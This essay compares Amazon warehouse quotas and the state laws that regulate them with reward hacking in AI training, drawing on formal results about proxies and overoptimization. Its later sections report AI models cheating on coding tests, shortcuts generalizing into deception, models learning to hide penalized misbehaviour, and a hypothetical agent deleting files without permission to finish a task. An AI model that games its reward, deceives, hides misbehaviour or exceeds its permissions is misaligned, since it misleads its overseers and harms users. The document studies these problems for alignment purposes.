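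A penalty and a limit give different results when speed becomes more valuable. In the busy season, the weighted score with the same penalty of 30 is highest at 320 items an hour, and injuries rise from 5 to 7. A manager can always justify another injury under this score if the gain in output is large enough. A limit of 5 injuries still allows only 280 items an hour, however much an extra item is worth.

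Under a limit, a safety improvement can lead to a faster pace instead of fewer injuries. Suppose new workstations halve the number of injuries at every pace. A manager with a limit of 5 injuries can then raise the pace to 360 items an hour, leaving workers no safer. Project Soteria's calculation of 341 picks an hour used up the benefit of extra staff and leave in the same way. With a penalty of 30 instead of a limit, the best pace would be 320 and injuries would fall from 5 to 3.5. An employer that wants to rule out the worst outcomes and still reward improvement needs both a limit and a penalty.

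A metric or limit based on injuries works only if managers record injuries honestly. A manager who is about to exceed a limit on recordable injuries has a strong reason not to record the next sprain. A limit on picks is harder to evade because the scanner counts them, but picks are only a proxy for strain, since picking 1,940 heavy items does more damage to the body than picking 1,940 light ones.

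A law is meant to work as a limit, but if the fine for breaking it is modest, a company can treat the fine as a penalty in a weighted score and decide that the extra speed is worth it.

### Laws that make employers disclose quotas

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, passed in 2021 and took effect at the start of 2022. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024), employers must give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it. The law also bars quotas that would keep workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the restroom or following safety rules. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

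Knowing the target can help even if the target stays the same. One Amazon worker told the Senate HELP Committee, "There's an existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is." Safety advocates argue in KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* that uncertainty about the required speed makes people compete and hurry, which increases the risk of injury. Someone who knows that 220 items an hour is enough can stop there. But an employer can also comply with a disclosure rule by giving workers a written quota of 350.

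In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 over two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that managers there had not adequately explained the quotas workers had to meet. The state counted 46,697 violations at one site and 12,320 at the other, at $100 each, according to 404 Media.

The case depends on what counts as a quota. Amazon argued that it did not need a quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner's office replied that the law covers any work that a person must do at a specified speed or face discipline.

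Amazon's ranking makes the notice requirement harder to apply. If the company still calculates its target from earlier weeks, as it did before the pandemic, it could print the target in advance. But nobody knows which rates will fall in the slowest five percent until the week is over. If the state's interpretation prevails, Amazon may find it easier to replace the ranking with a fixed minimum that everyone could meet at once. That change could help workers more than the notice itself.

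Amazon appealed the $5.9 million fine, SHRM reported, and was waiting for a hearing in June 2024. It is unclear whether there has been a ruling since, so the fine may not be final. The amount equals about an hour and a half of Amazon's profit at the 2023 level.

CalMatters (2024) reports that the state also cited and fined four other employers, including Sysco and Dollar General, after nearly 100 site visits, and that about 4,900 workers were to receive notices of their quotas. The commissioner's office had also contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those breaking the law a chance to correct their practices, which may achieve as much as a fine when an employer is willing to change. According to KQED, the commissioner told reporters that Amazon "declined to engage".

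### Breaks and ergonomic duties

Washington State issued the first citations under its quota law to a Safeway distribution center in Auburn. Insurance Journal's *Washington Issues Citations for Warehouse Quota, Safety Violations* (2025) reports a fine of $26,700 for several violations. State investigators found that Safeway had tracked restroom, meal and rest breaks to enforce changing quotas, had not told workers about the quotas in writing, and had not given them proper time for breaks.

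Whether an employer counts break time in the rate can matter as much as the target. If a worker has to average 250 items an hour and takes a ten-minute break, they have to work at a pace of 300 an hour for the remaining 50 minutes. If the break isn't counted, the required pace stays at 250. A law that protects breaks can therefore slow the work without setting a speed limit, but only if the employer also excludes break time from the calculation.

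In December 2022, New York enacted the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which requires employers to disclose quotas. A later law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Program, took effect in the summer of 2025 and goes further by requiring employers to identify and reduce ergonomic risks such as repetitive movement and heavy lifting. Debbie Berkowitz, a former OSHA policy chief, told Irizarry Aponte that federal regulators have no comparable ergonomic standard. OSHA has recommended fewer repetitions and more rest at several Amazon warehouses, but employers can ignore a recommendation more easily than a specific legal duty.

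The first major test of New York's laws is at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, JFK8, which employs about 6,000 people. In a letter of November 3, 2026, the state Labor Department told the Teamsters union and other groups that it had opened an investigation. Workers had complained that Amazon had not given them written quotas or submitted the required evaluations of ergonomic hazards. They also said managers refused to meet them about a safety plan staff had proposed that summer. Amazon says it complies with the Warehouse Worker Protection Act and does not use "fixed quotas", so New York may face the same question as California about what counts as a quota.

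The Warehouse Worker Protection Act caps penalties at $3,000 for each repeat violation, which safety advocates consider too low to deter a company of Amazon's size. How the state counts violations may matter more than the cap. The maximum penalty would be $18 million if the state counted one repeat violation for each of the warehouse's 6,000 employees, but $3,000 if it counted the warehouse once. California's $100 fines added up to millions only because the state counted 59,017 violations.

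None of this enforcement shows whether the laws have slowed the work or prevented injuries. Researchers could use the injury records that employers file with OSHA to compare how injury rates changed after 2022 at the same company's warehouses in California and in states without a quota law. They would also need the companies' scan records to see whether the pace changed, since injuries could fall for other reasons, such as new equipment or a greater reluctance to record them.

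## What happens when an AI system is trained against a proxy?

Training an AI system against a proxy usually makes it better at the real task at first. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the real result stops improving or gets worse. A system that scores well while failing the purpose behind the score is "reward hacking". Much of the theory dates from 2020 to 2022, when language models were far weaker than they are now. Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the theory more precise and extended it to systems that learn from several scores or use many tools.

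### How training raises a score

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the program makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. It uses only the scores, so if an answer scored 1 because the grader overlooked a mistake, training makes that mistake more likely too.

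The score can come from people, from another AI system or from an automatic check, according to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People are too slow to grade millions of answers, so developers ask them to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

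1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. If people tend to choose confident or neatly formatted answers, the reward model learns to score those features highly, whether or not the answers are right.

An AI judge is cheaper than human graders, but training then also rewards answers the judge mistakenly scores highly. Automatic checks, such as tests that run a program or compare a mathematical result with the known answer, are less affected by style, but they are narrow. If a check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a valid proof.

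### When the omitted things share a resource

An incomplete proxy is most harmful when improving what it measures means worsening what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes all draw on a limited resource, so at some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.

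One of their examples is a website that recommends posts. Its operator cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, variety and well-being each start at 6.4, and none of them can fall below zero. The results below assume the machine raises both measured attributes equally.

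| Proxy (revenue + engagement) | Variety and well-being, each | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

The operator gains at first because the site had been earning too little. True value peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls to well below its starting level by the end, even though the proxy has more than doubled.

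Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. In the example that value is zero, which limits the loss. The loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the trade-offs eventually become unfavorable, as they do when each further unit of revenue is worth less, or requires giving up more variety, than the last. The result also depends on the shared resource, because if lowering an omitted attribute frees nothing the machine can use, optimization doesn't push that attribute down.

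Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to protect attributes nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

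### Which proxies can be hacked?

Even without a shared resource, a proxy can mislead by ranking two courses of action in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, based a formal definition on this. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and J is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

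J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. The proxy is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

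The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The owner gets 0.9 rooms from the first policy and 1 from the second, but the proxy scores them 0.9 and 0, so it ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between them is unhackable only if it ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is when the true reward is the same for every policy. Restricting the system to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help.

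Skalse and colleagues stated that if a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some of the policies without ranking them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition. If each policy is treated as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one straight line. The original version fails for two policies of different value, because any proxy that distinguishes between them either matches the true ranking or reverses it, which makes it hackable.

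The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if the only bad switch is one that training would never find or that does almost no harm. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorem is a good reason not to assume that a proxy is safe, but developers can't use it to work out how much training is too much.

### Where the true reward peaks

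Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much training is too much in an artificial setting. Having people check the true reward thousands of times would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the "gold" model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these judgments to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies.

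They then optimized answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had a language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy scores to train the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers away from those of the original model. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score is

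best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. The larger β is, the sooner the proxy stops being a good guide. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It then shrinks, returning to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

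For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can also show when the number of answers, n, is too large. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Even with 60,000 answers, the selected one is better on average than one chosen at random. With these constants, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers.

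Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it on up to 60,000. This test is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the data would have been.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to become misleading for unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. High scores are then partly luck, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the real gain keeps growing with the score.

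Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score that optimization could reach. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty can prevent the gold score from declining, but in these experiments it did not raise the score at a given distance from the original model.

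The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. The language models were too weak to manipulate the grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's judgments to represent true quality.

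Ordinary training has no gold model, so developers can't calculate α and β. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to harm the true goal, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on how far they optimize. This argument, which they don't test experimentally, is convincing where developers can't measure the true goal at all. Where they can measure it occasionally, fresh judgments from people whose preferences did not train the reward model could reveal a decline in true performance soon after it begins.

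### How much does a good correlation protect?

Since almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, later work has studied how much harm a reasonably good proxy can do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a 2025 definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the system's behavior before training. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earned. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one requires an actual loss of true reward.

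Liu and colleagues prove a minimum for the change in true reward:

change ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

P is the improvement in the proxy, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new behavior has moved from the reference. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.2. If D is 5, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.4. The same improvement in the proxy is therefore more trustworthy when the system's behavior has changed less.

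The guarantee applies only if the new policy sticks to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. Even a perfect correlation in past data doesn't protect against a new kind of action. Goodhart's law works the same way in Baker's model of distorted incentives. The developer also has to guess r, because the true reward is hidden.

Liu and colleagues use the formula to train a system against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. They report better worst-case results in five simulated environments than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A cautious developer may prefer this approach, but it can give up some improvement if the proxy is better than the worst case assumes.

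### Adding a second reward

Developers often combine several rewards because one score doesn't cover everything they want. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire even when each reward measures something useful. In one example, a small language model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. It worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens after training on correctness alone, but gave the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens after training on the sum of a reward for correctness and one for brevity.

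In their mathematical model, this happens because a brief guess always earns the brevity reward and is occasionally right, while working through the problem usually gives a correct answer but rarely a brief one. The following numbers use one of their parameter settings, with each reward worth one point.

| Approach | Chance of being right | Chance of being brief | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
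| Brief guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Working it out | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Li and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting, training makes the system settle on the guess, which is wrong nine times out of ten, even if it starts out mostly working through problems. The proof covers only the average effect of each training step and a choice among three actions, so it doesn't establish that every real training run will collapse into guessing.

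A lower weight for brevity can help, but the safe weight depends on how hard the problems are. In the table, working the problem out has the higher total if brevity is worth less than 0.9 points. On harder problems, where working it out succeeds only 37 percent of the time, brevity would have to be worth less than 0.3. This fits the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which a lower weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another.

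To fix this, Li and colleagues reward brevity only when the answer is right. In the example, guessing then averages 0.20 points, while working out the answer still averages 1.01. The model Qwen3-4B solved 58.1 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts when trained under this rule, compared with 22.0 percent when the rewards were simply added. Its answers were also 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone. The rule works only if developers prioritize the right reward. Li and colleagues choose it by briefly training the model on each reward alone and seeing which changes the model least. This method picked correctness in all their tests.

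### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which rewarding a measured task draws effort from an unmeasured one, to AI evaluation. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort, such as computing time, among several aspects of quality. The evaluation covers only some of them. If w is the true importance of an aspect and r is its weight in the evaluation, the system behaves as if the aspect had the weight

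λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the system's behavior follows the evaluation almost entirely, and close to 0 if training has given the system the developer's real priorities.

In this invented example, λ is 0.5, the three aspects matter equally, and quality grows with the square root of effort.

| Aspect | True weight | Weight in evaluation | Effective weight | Share of effort |
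|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% |
| Good sources | 1 | Not covered | 0.5 | 8% |

Ideally, each would get a third of the effort. Accuracy gets too little because the evaluation measures it but gives it too little weight. Wang and Huang explain flattery by AI systems in the same way. If human graders can't always tell a pleasant error from an unwelcome truth, the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing people.

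Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal share of effort, and typically get less. They call reward hacking inevitable for this reason, but the result compares the system with an ideal one, not with the same system before training. A system can therefore hack its reward and still become more useful than it was. In the example, total value is only 9 percent below the ideal. If training also doubled the effort the system could usefully apply, total value would be 28 percent above the original ideal, with the same distortion.

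Wang and Huang propose an index, each aspect's effective weight divided by its true weight, to predict before a system goes into use where problems will appear. An index that is low compared with the others is a good warning sign. They also claim that any index above 1 means too much effort, which is not generally true. An aspect with an index of 1.5 would get too little effort if an equally important one had an index of 10.

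The problem will probably get worse as AI systems use more tools, because an evaluation has to cover each tool and each pair of tools that might interact. Five tools form 10 pairs, so there are 15 things to check. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, so there are 210. If developers write two checks per tool, they cover 10 of the 15 (67 percent) with five tools, but only 40 of the 210 (19 percent) with twenty.

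A developer could instead score only the final outcome, which depends on all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score contains too little information. But in their model the developer's true goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects, and a system trained on that number would have no distortion. Distortion therefore depends on whether the score gives each aspect the right weight, not on how many numbers the evaluation produces. In practice, outcome scores may still miss a lot, such as damage an agent causes while finishing a task.

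Wang and Huang report no experiments in the paper. They suggest testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture, without proof, that beyond some level of capability a system would gain by making its own evaluation less reliable, so a more capable system could produce worse results.

### Evidence from training and testing

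Reward hacking is common in experiments but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also noted that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. That was in 2022, before AI systems could work for hours with many tools.

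A newer concern is that cheating may spread from one task to others. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks used in the company's production training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated tests. Because Anthropic had supplied the information, the study shows that such spreading can happen but not how often ordinary training causes it. Wang and colleagues also report evidence that harmless-looking shortcuts can generalize into deception, and that such behavior can survive later safety training.

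Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a system is. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A high test score can therefore be poor evidence of ability, though the estimate doesn't show that training on a proxy caused the cheating.

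## Which lessons from warehouses carry over to AI training?

Rewarding one quality can damage another that competes with it. This lesson carries over best, because the same mathematics describes a warehouse picker and a language model. Other lessons depend on a looser analogy between companies. Most of the injury evidence doesn't carry over, because language models can't be physically injured.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gives examples of proxies failing in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and says it remains unclear whether these failures share a mechanism or are only superficially similar. Comparing the parts of warehouse rate systems with those of AI training partly answers that question for these two cases.

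### Who adapts and who bears the harm

| Part | Amazon's warehouses | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Senior managers | The developer |
| What the score covers | Items per hour, idle time and errors | Answers, as graded by a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check |
| What it omits | Careful lifting, help for colleagues | Whatever the grader misses, such as invented reasoning behind a correct answer |
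| Who or what adapts | Workers and their supervisors | The model and the developer's own staff |
| How the pressure works | Write-ups and the threat of dismissal | Adjustments to the model after each round of scoring |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly workers, sometimes customers | Users and other people, sometimes the developer |

In a warehouse, the person who adapts to the score is often the one who gets hurt. A picker who goes without a step stool risks a shoulder injury, which is a reason to use one even if no rule requires it. When a language model invents a source, the user is harmed instead, so nothing discourages the model from doing it unless earlier training has disposed it to be accurate.

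The closest human parallel to a language model is a worker whose shortcuts hurt somebody else. The factory workers in Fujian are an example, because their employer bore the cost of defects. The evidence on quality is therefore a better guide to AI training than the evidence on injuries. It is also stronger, because it includes a randomized experiment.

Amazon's scan record also differs from a training score because it can exist without being a target. Amazon would need scans to track its stock even if it ranked nobody. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that in deep learning the measure is by definition the target. A developer can stop training earlier, but any score used to train a model is still a target.

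### Gaps in a contract and gaps in a reward

Employers can't write down what a worker should do in every situation, so every employment contract has gaps. A reward function has gaps for the same reason. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), the main statement of this parallel, suggests treating the reward function as an incomplete contract between the designer and the AI system.

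Human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply the missing terms. A picker's instructions may not cover a colleague who collapses in the aisle, but the picker will stop to help. California law bars any quota that keeps workers from using the restroom, regardless of the employer's written rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill the gaps in its instructions as people do.

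Warehouses support this diagnosis better than they support Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's remedy, which is to give machines an understanding of unstated norms. Workers already have that understanding, and some still lift unsafely when the rate leaves no time to lift safely. An AI system that understood all the unstated norms could also ignore them if its training rewarded doing so.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2019 paper "mostly a conceptual framework", which is a fair criticism. The idea of an incomplete contract explains why a reward has gaps but, unlike the multitask model, doesn't predict which of the omitted qualities will suffer.

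*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) makes a stronger claim, that AI alignment and the economists' problem of delegating to an agent are identical in formal structure, not just analogous. This is nearly right for the multitask model, since Wang and Huang could reuse it with few changes. But problems with the same structure can still differ in anything the formulas take as given, such as what the agent can do.

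The best criticism of the parallel came from a debate about a different claim. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems that pursue proxies gradually gain influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit the large economic literature on agents who fail the people they work for. Carlier and Davidson (2020) answered in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that the literature offers little evidence either way.

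Carlier and Davidson found that economists' models nearly always assume the employer knows every action the agent could take. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. They also call the models brittle, because changing the assumptions can completely change the best incentive. Hanson responded that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied.

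Brittleness matters more for a formula that calculates the best reward to the cent than for a broad result that appears in several models, such as the harm to qualities the measure omits. The objection about unknown actions is harder to answer, because a developer may not foresee what a capable system will do to raise its score, whereas a warehouse manager can list most of the ways to save two seconds on a lift.

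Carlier and Davidson also pass on a reason for optimism from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the Industrial Revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. But over the same period governments passed safety laws and workers organized, so the improvement doesn't show that proxies would have been harmless without those restraints.

### What happens to the omitted qualities

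Five lessons from the warehouses are worth testing against AI training.

| Lesson | Does it carry over? | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted quality suffers when it competes with the scored one | Yes | Shared mathematics, with experiments on people and on AI |
| Adding a metric moves the problem unless it covers what matters | Yes | Shared mathematics |
| People who supervise by a metric adapt to it | Probably | Analogy between organizations |
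| Those who gain from a score can overrule evidence of harm | Plausibly | Analogy, based on one company |
| A limit holds where a penalty is traded away | Yes, if the system can't evade the limit | Shared mathematics |

The agent in the multitask model can be a person or a machine, as long as its behavior responds to the reward and the measured and unmeasured qualities of its work share a limited resource. For a warehouse picker that resource is time, and for a language model it is mainly the computing it can use on an answer. This is why, in the experiments by Li and colleagues, adding a reward for brevity could make a small model guess instead of working a problem out.

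Some qualities of an answer improve together. Wang and Huang note that effort spent on reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence, so a score that covers only accuracy also gives coherence some protection. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares the way qualities of an AI system's output affect each other to economists' distinction between tasks that make each other harder and tasks that make each other easier. To predict what training will damage, a developer has to ask which qualities the score omits and which of those compete with the scored qualities for the same resource.

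Adding a metric can worsen the neglect of whatever is still unmeasured. Suppose speed, accuracy and safety are equally important, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort it gets. In Wang and Huang's formula, λ is the influence of the evaluation on behavior. Here λ is 0.5 and each metric has a weight of 1.

| What the evaluation covers | Effort on speed | Effort on accuracy | Effort on safety | Total value, compared with the ideal |
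|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 67% | 17% | 17% | 94% |
| Speed and accuracy | 44% | 44% | 11% | 96% |

The accuracy metric is a good one, and total value rises slightly. But effort on safety, which still has no metric, falls by a third. A strict error count in a warehouse could take time away from careful lifting in the same way. If neglecting safety can lead to a disaster, the rise in total value is misleading, because the total is calculated as if neglecting any quality reduced value only gradually.

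Wang and Huang describe a cycle in which developers find one kind of gaming and correct the reward, then find new gaming in something they weren't monitoring. Amazon's fast-scan indicator in France had a similar gap, since it detected bursts of scanning but not careless movements.

Developers can also try to give the system the right priorities, which lowers λ. Wang and Huang's model implies that this approach and covering more qualities each make the other less useful, although they call the two complements. In the example, adding the accuracy metric raises total value by about 25 percent if λ is 0.9, by 2 percent if it is 0.5 and by almost nothing if it is 0.1. Gaps in the score matter less when the score has less influence on behavior. A picker who would lift carefully at any rate doesn't need a metric for lifting, but a manager who can't be sure of that still needs one.

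### People who depend on the score

Competition can make a metric a target for managers as well as for the people they manage. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competing individuals or groups. Amazon's supervisors answer for their teams' rates. Staff at an AI developer may also answer for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that customers use to compare models. Office workers like them can game a metric too, as some at Amazon did by inflating their AI-usage scores once a leaderboard tracked them.

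A warehouse supervisor who credits an audit for a stower's lucky day mistakes luck for improvement, and automated AI research could make the same mistake much faster. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) counts the evaluator as a component of any system in which AI agents do research, because the gains these systems report depend on how closely the score matches true quality. Some systems already rewrite their own software and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Suppose such a system tries 100 changes that do nothing, and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will appear to gain about 2.5 points.

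Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in training, in which the grader and the model adapt to each other and can develop the same blind spots. This resembles a supervisor and a worker who both learn to care only about the number, though the resemblance is limited because an automatic grader has no career to protect.

The multitask model can't predict whether a company will act on evidence of harm, because it assumes that the employer wants the true goal and merely can't measure all of it. That assumption may be false when somebody else bears the harm. Carlier and Davidson give the example of people under competitive pressure, perhaps in wartime, who use a risky AI system because they expect to benefit, even though this leaves humanity worse off. They think public economics suits this case better than theories about agents.

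Amazon's leaders refused to extend the pause in speed discipline, but this is only weak evidence about how AI developers would act, because it was one company's decision about disputed findings. Developers have a better incentive in one respect, since users who get bad answers can switch to another product, whereas Amazon probably loses few sales when a picker is injured. People who are harmed but aren't customers have no such leverage.

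### Limits and penalties

Suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 3 for deleting a file without permission. If deleting the file raises its chance of finishing from 50 to 90 percent, training favors deletion, because it gains the agent 4 points on average and loses it only 3. A 5-point penalty would be enough to prevent this, but not if the task were worth 20 points, because deletion would then gain 8. The same arithmetic applies to the warehouse manager in the busy season. If the agent's account can't delete files, the value of the task makes no difference.

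Developers can often enforce a limit more easily than a warehouse can, because they decide which tools an agent may use. In Glia, an automated research system that Akhbari describes, the supervising agent isn't permitted to perform any operations itself. Amazon can forbid a worker to lift a 90-pound box alone, but it can't make the lift impossible.

Marklund and colleagues argue for a broader limit, on how capable the system is. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, because specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. Simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions, and a system with the right amount of capability is both safe and useful. This supports setting limits rather than designing better scores, but the proof doesn't cover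 an objective that people keep correcting.

A limit on an AI system's capability is harder to apply than a limit on a warehouse worker's picks, because capability can't be counted with a scanner as picks can. A limit on recorded violations is easier to apply but also easier to evade, because penalizing detected misbehavior can teach a system to hide it.

### Bodies, rights and the option to leave

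Warehouse workers get tired and hurt, and they have rights. Injuring them to raise units per hour would be strongly objectionable even if that measure matched Amazon's profit perfectly. In AI training, even if the score perfectly matched the developer's goal, people could still object on behalf of users and others. They could object on behalf of the AI system only if such systems have interests of their own, which is disputed.

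A worker can also refuse the job, which is why the employer in the multitask model ends up paying for any burden it imposes. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies contract theory to language models and treats a model as rejecting the contract if it fails to converge on the desired output. But a worker who turns down a job keeps their time, whereas a model that fails to converge usually gets more training. Nothing obliges the developer to compensate the model, so this part of the theory doesn't carry over.

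Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages in models of AI agents. That may suit some future systems, but in current training a model doesn't receive a reward that it can spend. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar objection to using profit sharing or performance pay on AI agents, which are "wired differently to human beings". A bonus won't help a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar.

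People also understand what their work is for, and they can say when a target defeats that purpose. Workers' accounts gave the Senate HELP Committee much of its evidence, and Amazon could see from the number of workers leaving that it might run out of people to hire. A language model can complain, but training can change what it says about its work, and it doesn't quit. Developers therefore have to look harder for harm that a score doesn't measure.

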